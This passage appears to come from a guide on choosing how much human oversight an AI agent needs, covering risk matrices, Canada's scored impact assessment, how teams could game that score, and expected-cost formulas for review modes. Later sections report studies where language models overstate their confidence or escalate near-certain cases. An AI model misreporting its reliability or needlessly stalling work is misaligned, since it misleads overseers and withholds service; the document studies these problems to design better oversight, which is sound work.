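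In Tier 1, the requester's confirmation is a weak safeguard. The requester can tell whether her new password works, but she is a poor judge of whether she should have the access she asked for. An impostor who requests a reset will also confirm it. The retailer would have the same problem if it asked customers to confirm their own refunds.

Dayos's agent also reads every incoming ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. This sorting is a separate action with its own risk. If the agent mistakes a security change for a routine access request, it may try to resolve a ticket that it should have passed to a person. Dayos would need to test the sorting separately from the fixes.

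None of the three questions covers how often the agent makes mistakes. This is cautious for severe actions, because a good test score cannot move a security change into Tier 1. It is less cautious for mild actions, because an agent that got a third of all password resets wrong would still qualify, by these questions alone, to handle them without an engineer.

### Weaknesses in the ratings

Two careful people can rate the same action differently. Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 and changes to permissions in Tier 3, although granting someone access usually means changing her permissions. Dayos may be distinguishing, reasonably, between actions like opening a shared folder and becoming an administrator, but another team using the same labels could easily sort them the other way. "Fully reversible" is also debatable, because an employee who loses access to the payroll files will still remember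 the salaries she read there.

Sorting actions by risk remains subjective even with published rules. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sorts the actions of AI systems in software security by five criteria: consequence, reversibility, the time available for a decision, whether an independent check can verify the action, and whether an attacker could manipulate it. Each company sets its own thresholds for "low" and "high", and Ghanem acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare between companies.

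A retailer can at least make its ratings more consistent by defining thresholds in advance. For example, "high severity" could mean a loss of more than $500, or a customer locked out for more than a day. Two people could then rate each class of action separately and discuss any differences. Some organisations go further and use scored questionnaires.

Rare, severe harms are hard to place because there is little evidence of how rare they are. Suppose the agent never disclosed another customer's details in the data scientist's 2,000 test requests. A common statistical rule of thumb sets a plausible upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of tests, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At 900 requests a day, that would be more than one leak a day, so the test does not justify a rating of "low probability".

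Fraud makes the estimate even less reliable. IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which a team works out the steps an attacker could take and checks whether the system would stop them.

Ranking actions by severity multiplied by probability is also misleading. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both average $10. The retailer could absorb the smaller loss every week, but the larger one might put it out of business. A better rule uses severity to limit how much autonomy the product has. When there is time for an informed review, Ghanem's scheme generally requires a person to approve an action that has severe consequences or can't be undone.

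Small harms cause the opposite problem, because each one looks too minor to matter. If the refund agent handles 900 requests a day and gets 3% wrong, it makes 27 mistakes. If 20 of these are undeserved payments averaging $40, the retailer loses $800 a day, or $24,000 in a 30-day month. That would exceed the $20,000 limit its executives might set, even though a single $40 mistake would get the lowest rating on any matrix.

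Other harms appear only across a group. PDPC gives the example of a stock recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make similar trades at once, which makes the whole market more volatile. At Grab, a poor match might cost a driver a few dollars, but if the model slightly disfavoured drivers who finish work in one district, those drivers could lose a noticeable part of a year's income. A team that rates one allocation at a time, mainly for harm to life, would miss this. It should also rate the whole class of allocations at its expected monthly volume and compare how it affects different groups of people.

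### When nobody has time to review

If a person cannot realistically review an action, a company can either let the system act alone or decide not to deploy it. PDPC observes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, but it does not say which option should follow. Dayos's third question does not resolve this either.

The argument for autonomy is strongest where people could not do the work themselves. If Grab required approval for every match, passengers would wait much longer and hardly anyone would be safer. Ghanem also argues that people who approve many actions become complacent, and predicts that auditing a sample of tightly limited actions would catch more errors than approving each one. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

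However, speed and volume are often the company's own choice. A trading firm, for example, does not have to trade in microseconds. A company may also call human review infeasible when it is only expensive. The retailer could check 900 refunds a day if it paid for eight reviewers. If a shortage of reviewers counted in favour of autonomy, a company could justify more autonomy by cutting staff.

Sorting actions by risk also fails if it ignores whether human control is feasible. Kandikatla and Radeljić conclude from their matrix that an autonomous vehicle's safety-critical manoeuvres, such as avoiding a collision, require human confirmation or control. But a passenger couldn't approve emergency braking in time.

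Ghanem's better method compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time, a person cannot approve each case, so the company must either let the product act on its own within preset limits or not automate the action. Autonomy is acceptable if the company can easily reverse the action or verify it with an independent check. For example, a security system may block a suspicious source of internet traffic immediately if the block expires automatically.

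On this reading, Recommend mode won't work when there is no time for review, but the lack of time doesn't make the action safe. Grab's allocations can still run without human review because a bad match does little damage. A company should redesign or abandon an action that could do severe harm, can't be undone and can't be checked in time.

Driverless vehicles remain hard to place in the matrix. A fatal crash is irreversible, but nobody can approve each manoeuvre. The argument for allowing them has to be that they crash less often than human drivers, and the matrix doesn't include a comparison with human performance.

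### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The retailer can now sort its three classes of action by risk. It splits refunds further because small payments, large payments and refusals carry different risks.

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Probability of a mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Can a person review each case? | Provisional mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering order-status questions | Low | Low | It can send a correction | No, there are too many | Autonomous |
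| Paying refunds up to $50 | Low singly, larger in total | 2%, or 12% for translated requests | Partly | Only some | Autonomous, but Recommend for translated requests |
| Paying refunds over $50 | Moderate | Not yet measured separately | Partly | Yes | Recommend |
| Refusing refunds | Moderate | Not yet measured separately | Yes, if the customer complains | Yes | Recommend |
| Closing accounts for suspected fraud | High | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Recommend |

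Order-status questions warrant a low severity rating only if the agent's access is technically limited to the logged-in customer's orders. An agent that can search the whole database could give that customer someone else's address.

An agent that issues small refunds in Decide mode would in practice be in Autonomous mode. Nobody could watch hundreds of payments a day closely enough to stop the wrong ones, so most would go out unseen. It is more honest to classify small refunds as Autonomous and plan the audits accordingly.

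Translated requests need separate treatment because they produce so many of the errors. They make up 90 of the 900 daily requests, so checking them at four minutes each would take six hours a day. If reviewers catch every mistake in these requests, and if undeserved payments make up the same share of errors as before, the monthly loss would fall from $24,000 to about $14,400, which is below the executives' limit. These customers would wait longer for their money, so the retailer should treat the extra review as temporary and improve the agent. The $50 boundary is a guess until the retailer compares the modes by cost.

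Account closures stay in Recommend mode because a wrong accusation is serious and an employee has time to review the case. However, a real fraudster could keep claiming refunds while the case waits in a queue. To prevent this, the retailer could add a milder action that pauses refunds on a suspicious account for 24 hours and ends automatically unless an employee extends it. A mistaken pause would delay an honest customer's refund by a day at most, so the agent could impose it in Decide mode, with an employee on duty who can lift it. The closure would still wait for approval.

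## Scored questionnaires that set the level of human involvement

The retailer can settle its ratings in one meeting because it has one agent and a few action classes. A government with hundreds of systems can't expect every team to mean the same thing by "high severity", so it can use a scored questionnaire. Each team answers fixed questions about its system, each answer carries points, and the total determines the minimum human involvement required. Singapore's matrix leaves the company to decide that minimum.

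The main example is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. An impact assessment documents, before launch, whom a system could harm and how. The directive took effect in April 2019, and the government amended it on 24 June 2025, after the directive's fourth review. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting NIST's risk framework to Canada.

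### Systems that only assist an officer

Choosing Recommend mode doesn't exempt a department from the assessment. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision. The directive therefore covers a tool that summarises a client's file for an officer, or a chatbot that suggests a course of action to the officer. It doesn't cover a chatbot that directs the public to government websites, or software that applies a clear age limit set by regulation.

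If human approval exempted a system, a department could skip the assessment by adding an approval button. The scope is also broad because a system can strongly influence a decision before anyone makes it.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't bind private companies, but the government publishes the questionnaire under an open-source licence, so anyone may reuse it.

### From answers to a score

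The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures a department takes to mitigate it.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
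| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; reversibility and duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, recourse, privacy | 37 | 67 |
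| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 of the 77 points, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
3. Express the result as a percentage of 169 and find its band. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

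Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, then again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

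### What each level requires

Appendix C of the directive sets out the requirements for each level. The table follows the revised text in the Government of Canada's consultation document, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The directive adopted in June 2025 numbers some sections differently, so a department should take the exact wording from the adopted version.

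| Level | Minimum human role | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | The system may decide without direct human involvement. People take part in quality assurance and can override it. | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate impact | Same as Level I | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high impact | A person makes the final decision. People review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it. | At least one expert | Deputy head |
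| IV: very high impact | Same as Level III | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for the programme, the deputy head runs the department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

Levels I and II permit Autonomous mode because nobody has to watch individual cases, while Levels III and IV require Recommend mode. The minimum human role therefore changes only between Levels II and III. In the example above, a single mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision.

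No score rules a system out, since even a Level IV system can operate if the Treasury Board approves it. Dayos, by contrast, kept its agent away from the riskiest tickets. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted crime score.

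### What the fourth review changed

Before the review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The 2024 draft kept that rule and also required people to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, it added requirements that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. It also required an assistant deputy minister to approve these systems, which had previously needed no specific approval to operate.

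Under other proposals, departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, then use those records to correct problems. Before a system goes into use, they would also send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive. The draft dropped an option that had let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert.

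The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* page describes the adopted amendments more generally, as improvements to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also gained more detailed questions and more space for explanations.

### Tracing a visa assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a system to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad. The Government of Canada first released the system's assessment on its open data portal in January 2022 and updated the record in January 2025. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment alongside a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body.

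IRCC answered that the system uses personal information from several sources and that its process is not difficult to explain. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" on the grounds that the system sorts applications, automates only favourable decisions and follows the relevant law. These answers placed the system at Level II overall. At that level, the directive lets a system decide without direct human involvement but requires at least one expert to review the project.

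IRCC kept more human control than Level II requires. The system can find an applicant eligible for a visa, but it can't refuse her. An officer then checks whether she is admissible to Canada, can revisit her eligibility if something looks wrong, and makes the final decision. If nobody acts, the finding of eligibility stands, but the applicant doesn't get a visa. IRCC arrived at this arrangement by treating approvals and refusals as different actions, which the score alone would not have required.

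Officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis of an application, which should stop them from simply deferring to it. But they also can't check the reasoning behind an automated approval, so they must notice any problem from the file itself.

The National Research Council mainly reviewed the modelling. It praised the transparency of the system's decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of explicit tests, but recommended experimenting with more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. According to Das and colleagues, the Council paid less attention to how officers make decisions, even though the human role depends on this.

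Published assessments also show the score. One IRCC (2023) assessment had a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. It received no deduction and was rated Level II, with one expert review required. A machine-learning system that helps manage Employment Insurance work had a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I with no peer review required (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*). Both assessments used older versions of the questionnaire, so their scores can't be converted into percentages of today's 169-point maximum.

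### What the visa score missed

Sorting applications can affect how long people wait, even if the system never refuses anyone, and for some applicants a late decision may be as bad as a refusal. Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and examined the roughly 5% that directly concerned visitor visas. One applicant wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth in November. Others compared processing times of more than a year.

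The posts don't show that IRCC's system caused any delay, and people who write on Reddit may not be typical applicants. But the posts point to an effect that IRCC didn't address when it explained its "little to no impact" answer. Automatically approving some applications may be harmless in itself but still change who waits longest. The published assessment gives little detail on how the system's sorting affects the handling of applications, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

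The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund agent. If the agent pays simple claims within seconds and sends the rest to a queue, the retailer should assess the queue as well as the payments, because an honest customer with a complicated claim may wait a week.

### Templates without a score

Other impact assessments include questions about human oversight but don't score the answers, leaving the conclusion to the people who read them. Examples are Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, released publicly in June 2022 with a guide, and ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) compares Microsoft's template with Canada's questionnaire and a US federal version. A company might use such a template voluntarily, or alongside the data protection and fundamental rights assessments that EU law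 can require.

A written answer can describe the actual arrangement better than a yes or no can. For account closures, the retailer's product owner might write, "An employee sees the agent's reasons and the customer's last ten orders, and the account stays open until she approves the closure." A lawyer could then ask whether the employee also sees the customer's reply. If the only question were whether a human can override the system, this retailer would answer "yes", and so would one whose employees approve closures without reading them.

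But an unscored template depends on a reader who knows what to ask and has the power to object. Without such a reader, "An employee will oversee the agent" may be accepted as a complete answer. Two teams could also describe the same arrangement but choose different modes, one Recommend and the other Autonomous, and the form would not reveal the inconsistency.

### How a team could game the score

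Scoring makes the reasoning easier to audit. Someone who disagrees with the result can find the answer that led to it, ask for the evidence and recalculate the score. Departments also can't lower the requirements for a favourite project without changing an answer that they will later publish.

The people who answer these questionnaires usually want to launch the system. The Government of Canada invites teams to use its online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as often as they need, and it displays the score and the level. This helps teams compare designs, but it also lets them change a doubtful answer and see whether the level falls.

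The Government of Canada tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions. A retailer that had never tested translated refund requests could get a lower risk score than one that had tested them and found a 12% error rate. A company that adapts the questionnaire should give unknown risks the highest score until someone investigates them.

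Peer review is the main check on the answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first compare the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The Secretariat treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department.

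A team that understates its risks enough to reach Level I needs no peer review, so no reviewer will look for the understatement. This matters less for the human role, because that role is the same at Levels I and II, and a team trying to move from Level III to Level II would still face a reviewer. A company could check for understated risks by having someone outside the team re-score a random sample of low-scoring projects.

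### When a total hides a serious harm

Adding points together makes very different problems interchangeable. In Canada's questionnaire, questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and those about impact only 52. A system with the worst possible answers to every question about its decision and its impact, but no points elsewhere, would score 60, or 36% of the maximum. That would put it in Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

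A real system that harmful would probably pick up points in other areas, but it would need about 27 more to reach Level III, and whether it got them could depend on matters such as how its data is classified. The 15% deduction has a similar effect, because good record-keeping and consultation can lower a system's score while doing little to reduce its risk. An audit trail, for example, helps an investigator explain a wrongful refusal after the applicant has already lost months.

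A single total for the refund agent would also hide the differences between its action classes, so the retailer should complete a separate questionnaire for each class.

### Whether departments score consistently

There is little evidence on whether two teams would give the same system the same level. IRCC had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a question in Parliament. Researchers can read these assessments but can't tell from them whether another team would have given the same answers. Das and colleagues note that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment ask for a long explanation, so outsiders mostly see choices without the reasons for them.

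The closest thing to a government-wide study is *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, covering 42 departments and agencies. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that the register includes little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate them. The researchers studied the register's descriptions without auditing the systems or the impact assessments, so the study doesn't measure how accurately departments score themselves.

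Scores are also difficult to compare over time. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the Secretariat has changed the assessment's criteria and scoring since 2019 and regards the assessment as a work in progress. Revising a questionnaire that misses important harms is sensible, but a lower score in a later version may only mean that the scoring has changed. A better test would be to have two independent teams assess the same system with the same version, then compare their levels and differing answers.

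### Using a score as a minimum

A score is more useful for setting the minimum human role than for choosing the final one. IRCC's visa system shows that a department can add more human control than the system's level requires. The retailer could likewise let anyone in the assessment argue for more control, but allow less only if the facts behind an answer change.

The company should also keep a few rules outside the total score. For example, it could require an employee to approve every account closure, however well the agent scores on data and consultation. It would then use the score for routine cases, such as deciding whether a new type of delivery message needs approval.

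## Comparing the modes by expected cost

Sorting by risk provisionally left refunds over $50 in Recommend mode, and a scored questionnaire would set only the minimum human role. If more than one mode is still available, the retailer can compare them by expected cost, which is the average cost per case over many cases, including mistakes and the work of preventing them.

The idea is older than AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses it to choose between a person and an automatic system for detecting failures. The comparison depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions are worth, and how common failures are. The retailer needs more inputs, because in two of its three modes a person works alongside the agent.

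### The inputs and who supplies them

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the agent's outputs that are wrong | Data scientist | 4% |
| C | Loss from one uncorrected error | Product owner, with finance staff | $200 |
| r | Cost of one review | Product owner | $1.50 |
| d | Share of errors that a reviewer catches | Data scientist, from a trial with reviewers | 50% |
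| f | Share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns | Data scientist, from the same trial | 1% |
| a | Share of cases that the system flags to a supervisor | Data scientist, within the staffing that the product owner can provide | 15% |
| g | Share of all errors that fall among the flagged cases | Data scientist | 70% |
| k | Share of the loss that remains when someone catches an error after the agent has acted | Product owner, with payments staff and lawyers | 100% or 20% |

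The review cost is four minutes of a reviewer's time at $22.50 an hour. The loss per error takes more judgement to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for content moderation, where software decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. The estimate is based on the future business a company loses when undetected errors drive customers away. In that case, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. In the refund example, a review costs less than 1% as much as an error, so the retailer can afford to check far more of its agent's work.

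The value of k is easy to underestimate, because restoring a system to its earlier state may not undo what happened outside it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring those unrecovered effects and their cost. For a cancelled refund, the effects might include the time an employee spends explaining the cancellation.

### Deriving the formulas

In Autonomous mode, a share p of the outputs is wrong and each error costs C. The expected cost per case is:

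pC

In Recommend mode, the reviewer stops a share d of the errors before they take effect. The retailer pays for the errors she misses, the correct outputs she wrongly overturns, and her time on every case:

p(1 − d)C + (1 − p)fC + r

In Decide mode, the supervisor sees only the flagged cases. Flagged errors make up pg of all cases, and she catches a share d of them. Each catch saves (1 − k)C, because the agent has already acted. The remaining flagged cases, a − pg of the total, are correct, and she wrongly overturns a share f of those. The retailer also pays for a review of every flagged case:

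pC[1 − gd(1 − k)] + (a − pg)fC + ar

The formulas leave out the cost of running the agent, which is about the same in each mode, and the cost of making customers wait. They also use the same value of C for wrong payments and wrong refusals. If refused customers rarely come back, the retailer should give the two errors separate values.

### The refund example

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds over $50 and gets 40 of them wrong. In Autonomous mode, the errors cost $8,000, or $8.00 per refund.

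In Recommend mode, reviewers catch 20 errors and miss another 20, and the missed errors cost $4,000. Reviewers also overturn about ten of the 960 correct outputs, which costs $1,920. The reviews themselves cost $1,500, so the total is $7,420, or $7.42 per refund.

In Decide mode, the system flags 150 refunds, including 28 of the 40 errors, and supervisors catch 14. If payment is immediate and final, catching them saves nothing. The retailer still loses $8,000 to the errors, spends $225 on reviews and loses $244 through wrong reversals, which comes to $8.47 per refund. The $244 strictly shouldn't count, because nobody can reverse a final payment, but Decide would cost more than Autonomous even without it.

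If a 24-hour hold on payments lets supervisors recover 80% of the loss from each error they catch, catching 14 errors saves $2,240 and the cost falls to $6.23 per refund. Decide then becomes the cheapest mode, although the agent and its supervisors perform no better than before.

| Error rate and payment | Autonomous | Recommend | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, payment final | $8.00 | **$7.42** | $8.47 |
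| 4%, 24-hour hold | $8.00 | $7.42 | **$6.23** |
| 2%, payment final | **$4.00** | $5.46 | $4.50 |
| 2%, 24-hour hold | $4.00 | $5.46 | **$3.38** |

If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, Autonomous costs less than Recommend. Per 1,000 refunds, reviewers would prevent ten errors, saving $2,000, but introduce almost ten new ones, costing $1,960. The retailer would spend $1,500 on reviews to reduce the cost of errors by $40.

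### How far each input can move

All these inputs are estimates, so the retailer should check how far off each one would have to be to change the choice. At a 4% error rate with final payments, Recommend no longer beats Autonomous if reviewers catch less than about 43% of errors or wrongly overturn more than about 1.3% of correct outputs. The assumed values, 50% and 1%, are close enough to those limits that a few hurried reviewers could reverse the result.

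Making refunds reversible can save as much money as using a more accurate model. An agent in Autonomous mode would need an error rate of about 3.1% to match the $6.23 cost of Decide with a hold. Reaching that rate means removing more than a fifth of the agent's errors, and adding a hold may be much easier. But a hold makes customers wait a day for their money, and if that delay costs the retailer more than $1.19 per refund, Recommend without a hold is cheaper.

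The formulas also support the provisional modes for small refunds, assuming a loss of $40 per error and the same reviewers. Most small refunds have an error rate of 2%, so the expected cost per refund is $0.80 in Autonomous mode and $2.29 in Recommend. Translated requests have an error rate of 12%, which makes Recommend slightly cheaper, at $4.25 against $4.80 in Autonomous.

But the $50 boundary looks too low. If payments are final, an error costs about as much as the refund, and the error rate is 4%, review saves more than it costs only for refunds above $144. The retailer could raise the boundary once it has measured the error rate for refunds between $50 and $144.

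### Sending uncertain cases to people

Recommend mode costs as much for an obvious refund as for a doubtful one. If the agent can tell them apart, the retailer could keep only the doubtful refunds in Recommend mode and put the rest in Autonomous mode. The Decide formula gives the cost of this arrangement when k is set to zero, because the retailer hasn't yet paid the refund when the reviewer sees the case. At a 4% error rate, with the same 15% flagged, the cost is $5.67, which is less than that of any single mode.

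The retailer then needs a threshold for "doubtful". Chow (1957) studied this problem for machines that read printed characters, assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Under Chow's reject rule, from 1970, if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, a machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs 0.2, so the machine needs a probability above 80%. Once the probability is known to be above that threshold, a more exact estimate doesn't change the decision.

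DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for language models, with a threshold of 1 − r/C. The refund agent would have to be 99.25% sure before paying. But this assumes that the person always gets the case right. Allowing for reviewers' mistakes, a review is worthwhile only when the probability of an error exceeds:

(r + fC) ÷ [(d + f)C]

With the example's inputs, this is about 3.4%, so the agent should pay when it is at least 96.6% sure. This threshold also explains why reviewing every refund was cheaper than reviewing none when the average error rate was 4%, but not when it was 2%.

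The threshold also depends on what is at stake. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, under which a model refers a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the cost of referring it. The model therefore needs more confidence to decide a $900 refund than a $60 one.

Chow's rule depends on how likely the machine is to be wrong, but not on whether a person would do better. Learning to defer, which *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) traces to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), adds that comparison. A policy chooses, case by case, between the model's prediction and an expert's, and asking the expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. Sending a reviewer a photograph that is too dark for anyone to judge wastes $1.50, but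 a reviewer who speaks the customer's language may be able to settle a badly translated message immediately.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) say that most of these methods treat the expert's reliability as fixed. Because fatigue and bias can change her performance, they use her recent record to predict how reliable she will be on the next case. They report that, in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, their approach made better decisions about when to defer than earlier methods did. The retailer could use a similar approach to send fewer borderline cases to someone at the end of a long shift.

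### Calibration in language models

These thresholds require calibrated confidence, meaning that an agent is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. With a threshold of 96.6%, an agent that overstates its confidence by three points would pay some refunds that have only a 93.6% chance of being right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model, identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main obstacle.

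DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person. The accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to escalate ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually escalate even a near-certain prediction. Neither a model's size nor its family explained the differences.

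The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

Instructions alone may not correct this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the small model Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating, it made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. Also letting it reason at length raised this to 79%. Training it on worked cost calculations raised the score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompts stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, which a refund request doesn't. Without that figure, the trained model scored about 84%.

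Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking, which is the ability to give doubtful cases lower confidence than sound ones. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate their chance of success on 100 programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, agents using GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%. Rescaling their estimates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But given one success and one failure, these agents ranked the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident but didn't improve their ranking, although it may have improved ranking by the other two models tested.

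Poor ranking lowers g, the share of all errors that fall among the flagged cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems, some using newer models, on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the less confident half of each system's answers contained between 56% and 70% of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

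The refund example was more optimistic, with 15% of cases containing 70% of the errors. If the retailer had to flag half its refunds to find 70% of the errors, Decide with a hold would cost $7.45, slightly more than Recommend. Holding only the flagged refunds before payment would still be cheaper, at $6.89.

Ranking can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Two of the systems Chatrath and colleagues tested were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time, but to meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. These review rates depend on the assumption, which the study did not test, that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive.

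Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They accepted a threshold only if a cautious lower estimate of reliability also met the target. One system reached 76.2% reliability with 10.9% of cases under review but failed because its lower estimate was 72.5%. The retailer should test its own threshold the same way, or it may choose one that only suits its sample.

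Training can improve the confidence signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decisions were wrong. For GPT-4o-mini on one dataset, it reduced the number of reviews from 331 to 148 and the reported cost from $132 to $38. These figures overstate the saving because the cost formula already excludes the loss from each caught error, then subtracts that loss anyway. Without that subtraction, the cost is about $219 for the best simpler method and $123 for the new one, compared with $127 for trusting every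 output. The second model made review much more efficient, but it saved only about $4 over trusting every output because a review costs 64% as much as an error.

An agent that works in several steps can have calibrated confidence at each step without having it for the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both will be right in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on whether the errors occur together. In their experiments with tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The retailer should therefore test the agent's confidence against whether the refund was right, even if the agent also reports its confidence in reading the photograph and finding the order.

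Costs can also build up over several steps. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the costs of all the decisions in a case. It assigns a higher cost to decisions that go to a person and adds a penalty for wrong decisions that the agent makes alone.

### What an average leaves out

Expected cost is an average, so it doesn't show who bears the errors. Customers who use a translation tool bear more than their share of them, but the expected cost would be the same if those errors were spread evenly. It also depends on whether C includes customers' losses as well as the retailer's own.

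Human review may not make the errors fairer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which giving people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. The retailer should therefore measure p, d and f separately for each group it has reason to worry about.

A guess about the probability of a rare disaster can change which mode is cheaper. Suppose a fraud ring could use a flaw in the agent to steal $2 million, and a reviewer would stop it. If the chance is one in a million per refund, the expected cost of Autonomous mode rises by $2.00 per refund. At a 2% error rate with final payments, that brings it from $4.00 to $6.00, which makes Recommend cheaper at $5.46. If the chance is one in ten million, the increase is only 20 cents and Autonomous remains cheaper.

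A daily limit on total payments would protect the retailer better than a more careful guess. Executives can also set a limit on severe losses. The method in *READY or Not* lets a company cap either the probability of a specified disaster or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, then choose the cheapest arrangement within that cap.

Expected cost also doesn't account for rights. Closing an honest customer's account might cost the retailer only $300 in lost orders, but if the law entitles her to human review, the retailer can't choose Autonomous mode to save money. The same applies if executives have ruled out closing accounts without review. In either case, the formulas can still help the retailer decide how much to spend on the required reviews.

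## Testing whether people can do the review they are given

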